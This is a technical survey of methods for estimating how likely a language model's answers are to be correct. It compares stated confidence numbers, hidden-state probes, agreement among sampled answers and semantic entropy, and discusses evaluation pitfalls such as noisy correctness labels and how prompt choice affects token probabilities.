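Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that it worked better when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it, called P(IK), but these predictions were less well calibrated on new tasks. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence in words, using its measured accuracy as the target.

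Tian and colleagues showed that chat models such as GPT-4 could state fairly well-calibrated confidence numbers without special training. Their result is weaker evidence that stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They compared stated numbers with probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers, a method closer to measuring agreement than sequence probability. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was lower with stated numbers (0.024 versus 0.078), but so was the area under its accuracy-coverage curve (0.937 versus 0.950). (The paper labels this area "AUC", but it is not AUROC.) Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, then compared many prompts and ways of combining samples, and found that overconfidence persisted.

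### Why the numbers cluster

Models that rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use few of the 101 possible values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, elementary mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 distinct values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct.

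One likely cause is that some numbers are much more common than others in the training text. Results on other scales support this explanation. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 60 and 100, the models' answers still clustered near the top. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, more than 58% of each model's numbers were still multiples of five, and up to 21% fell clearly outside the range.

The way software chooses tokens adds to the clustering. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.9 after one answer and 0.5 after another, with the remaining probability on lower numbers. At a temperature of 0, it will probably write "95" both times, so the text won't show the difference.

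Clustered confidence scores can still rank answers well. The six models had average AUROCs from 0.74 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Dai and Wang also found that a 0–20 scale worked better than a 0–100 scale for every model. They measured that improvement after splitting confidence at a fixed threshold, so AUROC might not improve by as much.

### Eight values for 872 reviews

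Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, examined how clustering affects selective prediction on four classification tasks. Two tasks covered the sentiment of film reviews, one covered the topics of questions, and one covered how well products match search queries. On SST-2, a set of 872 film reviews to label positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight distinct confidence values, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews.

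Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers on those reviews gives 97.9% accuracy. An operator who wants 98% would have to use the next available threshold, which rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%.

The researchers compared five methods by AUARC, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected, where higher is better. They drew the curve both with straight lines between the reachable thresholds and with steps. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results averaged over the four tasks. It also shows the number of tokens each method uses relative to asking for the label alone.

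| Method | AUROC | AUARC, linear (rank) | AUARC, stepwise (rank) | Share in five commonest values | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% | 4.0 |
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.689 | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% | 2.3 |
| Mean stated number over four samples | 0.678 | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% | 6.8 |
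| Probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% | 1.0 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement between samples fell from first to last of four methods on the same data when the points on the curve were no longer joined by straight lines. Four samples give only a few levels of agreement, and straight lines overstate how well such coarse scores perform, here because the curve by convention reaches perfect accuracy when the operator rejects everything. Agreement also had the lowest AUROC, which doesn't depend on how the points are joined.

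### Recovering the lost detail

Merdjanovska and colleagues then used the token probabilities behind the stated digits. If $x_i$ is the tens digit and $x_{i+1}$ the units digit, the new score is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_i=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_{i+1}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes 95, having assigned the tens digit a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and the final 5 a probability of 1. The weighted score is 93. If the tens digit's probabilities had been 0.6 for 9 and 0.4 for 7, the model would still have written 95, but the weighted score would have been 87.

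On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four tasks, stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the best method in the table, with the same compute as a plain stated number.

However, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the method orders the answers only slightly better and mainly gives operators more thresholds to choose from. Some of the gain in AUARC may come from breaking ties, since even ordering tied answers at random tends to raise a stepwise area. The formula also treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation, and does not account for 100, the number that some models state most often.

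### Small models near the ceiling

The confidence levels that small open models state can cluster so tightly that they barely help rank the answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. Cacioli pre-registered the study, publicly fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence percentage.

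On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two models never went below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B. The limited separation between correct and incorrect answers came from the few answers with lower stated confidence.

All seven models failed a validity test that splits answers at 50% confidence and checks whether each side has enough of them. Failing this test doesn't by itself show that a signal ranks answers badly, because a signal that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one would also fail if it never fell below 50%. The low AUROCs are better evidence that the models separated correct from incorrect answers poorly.

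Results were worse with a ten-step verbal scale. Five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, although accuracy had been between 59% and 76% with the numeric prompt. The instructions asked the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, which may have led them to skip the answer. Cacioli notes that the failure may be specific to this prompt. The study also used only trivia questions and a temperature of 0. It shows how these models respond to a minimal request, and a better prompt might produce better results.

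### Hidden states and the stated number

A model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token at each of its layers. Researchers can use answers labelled right or wrong to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the model's stated confidence does, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

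Xi and colleagues trained probes on 10,000 trivia questions for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each probe used the model's hidden state after the chain of thought, just before the answer. In both models, the probe separated correct from incorrect answers better than the model's stated confidence did on all four sets of factual questions. For Qwen, the probe's AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence, on questions about named entities, and 0.826 compared with 0.705 on questions from Google searches, although the probe was not trained on either set.

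Other studies found similar gaps between what probes detect and the confidence a model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe was better calibrated than a forecasting model's stated probabilities, which had an AUROC of only 0.587 on one set of questions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input. The model's stated confidence behaved more like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible.

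The comparison favours the probe, which is trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the stated number involves no such training. A classifier trained on visible clues is a fairer comparison. Xi and colleagues trained one on the length of the reasoning, signs of hesitation, the stated number and token probabilities. With Qwen, the classifier did better than the stated number on familiar trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.858 against 0.825, but it did not transfer well to the other three sets, where it averaged 0.697 against 0.715.

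Two papers give reason to doubt that hidden states add much. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes in ordinary text generation, and that crude correctness labels could make probes appear informative. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features, a difference within the noise. One of those features was the question's category, which largely determined its difficulty.

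There is good evidence that hidden states can predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence, but weaker evidence that they contain much information a careful reader couldn't get from the question and answer. Probes are also better at distinguishing between questions than between answers to the same question. For answers to the same question, the probes of Xi and colleagues had AUROCs of only 0.650 and 0.637.

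### Training the model to state a better number

Most users can't read a model's hidden states, so researchers have tried to train models to state more informative confidence. Cacioli (2026) attempted this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most frequent answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

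The pre-registered version failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509. It kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets, and the model learned to state high confidence on every question.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain depended on the targets matching their questions. This second run was not pre-registered. The model stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence, which gives an operator only one useful threshold, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

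Although the title refers to self-consistency, the targets are based on the number of correct samples, which requires an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times agrees with itself perfectly but gets a target of 5%. For the same reason, the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten-sample signal doesn't show how well agreement separates correct from incorrect answers.

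Xi and colleagues did train on true agreement, the share of samples that gave the same answer, and compared it with two other targets. The table gives the AUROC of the stated number after training on trivia questions:

| Training target | Qwen, trivia | Qwen, other sets | Ministral, trivia | Ministral, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.825 | 0.715 | 0.669 | 0.636 |
| Agreement | 0.876 | 0.753 | 0.809 | 0.722 |
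| Share of samples correct | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.826 | 0.734 |
| Probe score | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.887 | 0.783 |

Agreement, which needs no answer key, did about as well as the share of correct samples, and the probe's scores did best. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because the probe's scores come from the model's own hidden states. When they retrained Qwen without changing its stated numbers, AUROC stayed close to the original (0.814 and 0.723), so the new targets account for most of the improvement.

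### Asking about wrong alternatives

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) presents another method, which needs no training. A model with little information about a person may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, though the two claims can't both be true. The paper attributes this to suggestibility, meaning that a claim's presence in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it.

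Their method has the model generate plausible wrong alternatives, called distractors, and asks for its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer $c_0$ by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_c w(c)\,f(c)\bigr)}$$

If the answer gets 0.9 and two distractors get 0.8 and 0.7, the normalised confidence is 0.9/2.4, or about 0.38. If the distractors get 0.05 and 0.03, the normalised confidence stays at 0.9. The weight $w(c)$ comes from a small language model that checks whether statements imply or contradict each other. This weight reduces the influence of distractors that repeat one another or are compatible with the answer.

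The separate requests matter because a model that lists several guesses in one reply can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 1, which hides the inconsistency.

With P(True) as the confidence, normalising raised AUROC on trivia questions in all four models in the main comparison, for example from 0.817 to 0.853 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.702 to 0.791 in Gemma 3 4B. Much of this gain came from the weights, since Qwen's AUROC was only 0.778 without them. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, normalising raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.644 to 0.729, but sequence probability reached 0.800 with far less computation. With only written numbers instead of P(True), the normalised score's AUROC was just 0.607, so the method loses much of its value where users can't read token probabilities.

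### Do reasoning models state more useful confidence?

Much of the pessimism about stated confidence comes from studies of older or smaller models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning training. The advantage remained when they gave the other models a second turn to assess their confidence, or asked them for several guesses. Better calibration does not necessarily mean better separation of correct from incorrect answers, but *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found average AUROCs well above chance for reasoning models' stated confidence.

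Switching reasoning on and off within one model gives a cleaner comparison. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this on their four classification tasks:

| AUROC | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.689 | 0.682 | 0.710 | 0.732 |
| Probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.529 | not available | not available |

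Reasoning barely changed how well the stated number separated correct from incorrect answers, and the numbers remained clustered. But the label's probability now separated them little better than chance, as one would expect if the reasoning had already settled the answer. Stated confidence therefore became more useful relative to the probability of the written answer. Xi and colleagues also found that stated confidence did better in Qwen3-14B after reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.825 on trivia, compared with 0.636 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. The advantage does not extend to every model and task. On the hardest factual questions in that study, Ministral answered only about 6% correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.531.

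## What does agreement among repeated answers reveal?

Asking a model the same question several times shows how often its answer changes. The probability of a single final answer doesn't show this when the model reasons before it answers. Repeated sampling needs only the text of the answers, so it also works where users can't read token probabilities. Its main drawback is that ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one.

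### From samples to groups

The procedure samples $K$ answers to the same question, usually between 5 and 20, at a temperature above 0. A program then decides which answers are the same, which is the hardest part, and computes a score from the sizes of the resulting groups.

Exact matching is enough when the answer has a fixed form. The program extracts the option letter or final number from each response, removes differences in formatting and compares what is left. Two runs that reach 42 by different reasoning count as agreeing.

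Agreement is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" are the same answer and "Corinth" is a different one, but exact matching counts them as three different answers.

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each entails the other. They test each answer together with the question, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing about capitals. Their algorithm compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, using a small classifier trained to recognise entailment. If the entailment holds in both directions, the answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one. Since the classifier makes mistakes, the groups can depend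 on the order of the answers.

Some answers are neither the same nor entirely different, such as "Olympia" and "Greece". Lin and colleagues therefore also give each pair of answers a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. This can be the share of words that the two answers have in common, which is easy to compute but can miss a "not", or the classifier's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. The simplest score is the average similarity over all pairs. Another is a fractional count of meanings. If $d_i$ is the sum of answer $i$'s similarities to all the answers, including itself, and $\mu_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $w_{ij}/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, the count is

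$$U=\sum_k \max(0,\mu_k)$$

When the similarities are all 0 or 1 and form clean groups, $U$ equals the number of groups. $U$ was slightly above 2 for ten answers about which rock band Roger Waters belonged to, and almost 6 for ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Let $n_c$ be the number of samples in group $c$. The agreement for an answer in that group is $n_c/K$, and researchers usually report it for the largest group. Semantic entropy uses all the groups:

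$$H=-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{K}\ln\frac{n_c}{K}$$

Semantic entropy, measured in nats, is 0 when all $K$ sampled answers mean the same thing and reaches $\ln K$ when no two do.

| Split of ten samples | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-3-1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6-1-1-1-1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 5-5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The top two rows have the same agreement because the largest group has six samples in both. The entropy is higher for 6-1-1-1-1 because the other four samples are all different. It is unclear whether this makes the majority answer less likely to be right. Four different answers may mean that the model has little information about the subject, but an answer given three times is a more serious rival than an answer given once. Ranking by the gap between the two largest groups would give 6-1-1-1-1 higher confidence than 6-3-1, while ranking by entropy would do the opposite.

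The 5-5 split has the lowest entropy of the three, yet half the samples contradict whichever answer the system chooses. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread, not whether the chosen answer is right, though the two are related.

Where token probabilities are available, they can replace the counts. Each group's probability is the sum of its members' sequence probabilities, divided by the total for all the sampled answers:

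$$\hat P(c)=\frac{\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)}{\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)},\qquad H=-\sum_c \hat P(c)\ln\hat P(c)$$

In the earlier example, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" shared most of the probability, the entropy is 0.94 over exact wordings but only 0.33 over meanings.

This weighted version comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Kuhn and colleagues had averaged $-\ln P(c)$ over the groups, giving each group equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the equal-weight version gives 1.34 and the weighted version gives 0.90, so papers that report "semantic entropy" may not compute the same number.

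Token probabilities can help when a very rare answer turns up by luck among ten samples, because a plain count gives it a tenth of the distribution. In most cases they add little. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that versions with and without them gave nearly the same values on average.

### The founding experiments

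Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an early family of open models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions on supplied passages (CoQA) and 8,000 trivia questions without passages (TriviaQA). An answer counted as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

| Score from ten samples | CoQA | TriviaQA |
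|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Length-normalised entropy, no grouping | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Grouping answers by meaning helped by only one to three points. The advantage also depended on how correctness was judged. It almost disappeared on CoQA when an answer had to match the reference exactly, as the AUROCs fell to 0.675 with grouping and 0.673 without. On trivia, the number of distinct meanings was a fairly good signal by itself, averaging 3.89 for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

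The 2024 study, published in *Nature*, found a much larger advantage. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they change from one random sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers G12D.

Six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answered questions in full sentences, with questions drawn from trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Grouping helped more here than it did with short phrases, probably in part because sentences allow more ways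 of phrasing the same answer.

These results established semantic entropy as a standard method, but they don't show that it is better than every signal that takes less compute. The main comparison did not include the probability of a single greedy answer, which Aichberger and colleagues later found slightly better than entropy measures computed from ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues also say that the method can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

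Semantic entropy has performed less well in later tests. McCabe and colleagues compared ten scores on five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Two estimates of the number of meanings, one of them Lin and colleagues' fractional count, ranked errors better overall than semantic entropy. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured an average AUROC of only 0.610 for semantic entropy across 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images. They attribute this to how the method groups answers.

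### Mistakes in grouping

A program can split answers that mean the same or merge answers that differ. Here is what each mistake does to ten samples whose true split is 6-3-1:

| Grouping | Groups found | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6-3-1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Splits the six into four and two | 4-3-2-1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| Merges the six with the three | 9-1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

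The model looks less certain when the program splits its answers into more groups, and more certain when the program merges them. In an example of splitting from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998. The program put them in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, although the difference probably didn't matter to the question.

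Hoche and colleagues found that entailment classifiers often treat answers with the same meaning as different when their lengths differ. Pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." had an average similarity of 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers for comparison, made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to contradictory pairs that differed only in the key fact.

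The researchers then trained their own encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. Grouping answers with this encoder raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726, and from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA. The samples and the entropy formula stayed the same, so the better grouping accounts for the gain. Training the encoder required answers labelled correct or incorrect, which the original method doesn't need, though these came from a different dataset and a different model. The low starting point may also partly reflect the classifier used to judge entailment, since Farquhar and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 for that step.

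Lin and colleagues also found that the measure of similarity mattered more than the formula applied to it. Treating answers as similar when they didn't contradict each other worked worse than requiring entailment. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, one model gave ten vague answers, including "There's no cure" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of them contradicted each other, so the contradiction-based score wrongly indicated low uncertainty.

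More elaborate grouping doesn't always help. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with entailment on two sets of short factual questions, and the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% were clearly wrong. Grouping by a large language model seems fairly reliable on such questions, with an accuracy of about 94% in the audits that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites. Entailment fails on computer code, where Bouchard and colleagues found that it put all the sampled programs in one group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts. Researchers group programs by their behaviour instead.

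### Uncertainty about a question and about an answer

Suppose ten samples split 9-1 on each of two questions. The system shows the majority answer to the first question and the minority answer to the second. Semantic entropy is 0.33 for both because it depends on how the samples split, not on which answer the user sees. The share of samples that match the displayed answer is 0.9 for the first question and 0.1 for the second.

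Lin and colleagues call the score for the question uncertainty, $U(x)$, and the score for a particular answer $s$ confidence, $C(x,s)$. The average similarity between all pairs of samples is a question-level score. The average similarity between one answer and all $K$ samples is an answer-level score:

$$C(x,s_i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_{ij}$$

If the similarities are all 0 or 1, this score is the agreement for that answer. When Lin and colleagues graded each of 20 samples separately, answer-level scores generally predicted correctness better than question-level scores, which give all 20 samples the same value.

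The share of answers in the largest group is a confidence score for the majority answer, so it can mislead if the system shows a different one. Researchers therefore need to say which answer they are scoring. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 but graded a separate answer generated at 0.1. That answer will usually match the majority, but semantic entropy can't show when it doesn't.

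Accuracy can also change with which answer is graded. Hobelsberger and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.793 for average similarity among five trivia answers and 0.841 for sequence probability. However, 51% of the graded answers were correct in the similarity test and 61% in the probability test, so the two AUROCs were measured on different sets of answers.

### Temperature

At a temperature of 0, the samples are normally identical, so their agreement carries no information. Raising the temperature reveals more of the alternatives. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, ten samples will all be the same about 11% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to about 55%, which makes the same model look much more certain.

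*HACK* (2025) found that more of the wrong answers from Mistral models looked certain by semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

At very high temperatures, the answers stop making sense. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the accuracy of the grouping fell from over 92% to 61%. Farquhar and colleagues later used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to how the answers were sampled.

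Other researchers think the temperature matters more. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, conclude that it is fundamental to the quality of the estimates and that searching for the best value takes a lot of computation. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that the usual fixed temperatures poorly separated right answers from wrong ones, and that tuning the temperature improved both ranking and calibration.

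The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that higher temperatures made single answers less accurate but, with enough samples, made the majority answer more accurate. With few samples, lower temperatures worked better.

### The number of samples

Agreement in a small sample is only a rough estimate of how often a model gives an answer. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, that answer will appear four to eight times in about 90% of sets of ten samples. An alternative that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from about 35% of those sets.

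Because samples miss some meanings, semantic entropy tends to be too low. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing estimates from ten samples with estimates from 100. To allow for the missing meanings, they borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If $k$ is the number of groups found and $f_1$ is the number of groups with only one member, the estimated number of meanings is

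$$\hat S=\frac{kK}{K-f_1}$$

The formula estimates 3.3 meanings for the 6-3-1 split and 8.3 for the 6-1-1-1-1 split, because an answer that appears only once suggests that the sample missed others. The formula breaks down when every sample is different, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with Lin and colleagues' fractional count.

Entropies from different numbers of samples are not directly comparable. On 175 programming problems, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured an average entropy of 1.22 for GPT-4o with five samples and 2.23 with 30. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides entropy by $\ln K$, its largest possible value with $K$ samples, to put different sample sizes on one scale. This only partly solves the problem, because after the same division, GPT-4o's 30-sample average would be more than a tenth lower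 than its five-sample average.

Drawing more samples doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of answers much. Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond ten samples, and Lin and colleagues got useful rankings from three. Ordinary sampling also produces many duplicates when answers are short. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* instead uses beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel, and reports better scores that vary less between runs. But when Kuhn and colleagues had earlier computed semantic entropy from the answers of a randomised beam search, AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735, so beam search may need a score designed for it.

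### The number of possible answers

On a question with four options, the most common answer must get at least a quarter of the samples, which means at least three out of ten. A model that guesses at random between yes and no averages 0.62 agreement over ten samples. The same agreement on a free-text question, where dozens of wrong answers are possible, is much better evidence that the model knows something.

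Similarly, entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats with two options or 1.39 with four, while ten free-text answers can reach 2.30 if they all differ. If the publisher's editors rank a mix of yes-or-no and free-text questions by either score, they will tend to trust guesses on the yes-or-no questions too much.

Questions with many right answers cause the opposite error. McCabe and colleagues included a set of questions with up to 722 acceptable answers each. If a model gives ten different acceptable answers to such a question, its answers have the highest possible entropy even though all ten are correct.

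## What can distort a comparison between signals?

Mixing yes-or-no questions with free-text ones can make agreement look better or worse than it is on either kind alone. Other experimental design choices have similar effects, some large enough to change which of two signals ranks answers better.

### Errors in the correctness labels

Any method of labelling thousands of answers makes some mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the harm these mistakes do depends on whether they are related to the signal being tested.

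Suppose first that the mistakes are unrelated to the signal. Let $t$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $w$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(t+w-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

If $t$ and $w$ are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 are measured as 0.74 and 0.66. Each AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth, so with enough answers the better signal still has the higher measured AUROC.

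Errors in labeling answers as correct or incorrect can change how signals rank if the errors are related to one of the signals. Many studies label an answer by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, divides its length by the length of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. A study that uses a threshold of 0.5 would mark the second answer wrong.

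Suppose a model gives ten short answers and ten long ones, and half of each group are correct. Ranking short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness. But if the grading program wrongly marks three of the five correct long answers as incorrect, the AUROC rises to 0.66. Raw sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers, so these grading errors can inflate its AUROC too, while they may not inflate that of a length-normalised score.

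Santilli and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. Four open models with about 7 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets in single sentences. The researchers compared eight scoring methods using seven ways of labelling the answers. The labels came from word overlap, the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or models acting as judges. The ranking of the scoring methods changed with the labels. Scoring answers by length alone was competitive with the other methods under overlap-based and embedding-based labels, but came last under the judges' labels.

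Four people also assessed each of 450 answers from one of the models. The model judges' labels matched theirs best, while most of the overlap and embedding labels matched poorly, often because of a badly chosen threshold. This is good evidence that the overlap-based labels had unfairly favoured some signals. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that such labels overstate how well methods detect errors.

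A model that judges answers can also share a bias with the confidence signal being tested. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one model both supplies the signal and judges the answers, its mistakes as a judge may be correlated with its confidence, which would inflate the AUROC. They expect the effect to be limited because judges make relatively few mistakes. Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove every shared bias, since the judge's verdict and the first model's stated confidence might both depend on an answer's writing style. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

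Researchers can also favour their own method through their choice of labels. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) picked the most favourable labelling method for each of 14 scores. The minimum token probability then ranked among the top three in 50% of cases, up from 12.5% under labels averaged over several judges. Answer length ranked among the top three in 31% of cases even under the averaged labels, so it can be a clue to correctness in these tests, as it is in mathematics.

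Judges also add random variation. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between signals. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten brought little further improvement. Tasks with exact checks, such as programming tasks with test suites, don't need a judge.

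### Where the token probabilities come from

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the probability of an answer after any prompt, even a prompt that didn't produce the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much the choice of prompt matters. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 answers each. Each reply contained both a short guess and the model's stated probability that the guess was correct.

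The researchers then kept the answers, the stated confidence and the correctness labels fixed. They changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its length-normalised sequence probability:

| Text before the answer | AUROC of sequence probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question from the user, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
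| The original prompt, with "Guess:" opening the model's reply | 0.757 | 0.702 |

On average, stated confidence was clearly better in the top row and sequence probability was better in the bottom row. The absolute gap between the two signals averaged 0.145 in the top row, and moving to the bottom row shifted the gap by 0.189. Sequence probability ranked answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. The better signal changed in 13 of them, and in eight of those the lead exceeded sampling noise both before and after the change.

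Most of the shift came from the instructions. When the reply began with "Answer:", the AUROC was 0.549 after the question alone and 0.722 after an instruction to give only a short guess. Also asking for a probability barely changed the ranking. The instruction probably matters because a model given only the question might start a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly reflects the answer's format.

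When a system scores its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend computing each answer's probability after the same prompt that produced it. A further test supports this. For answers given to the short-guess instruction, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.775 after that instruction, 0.730 after the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question.

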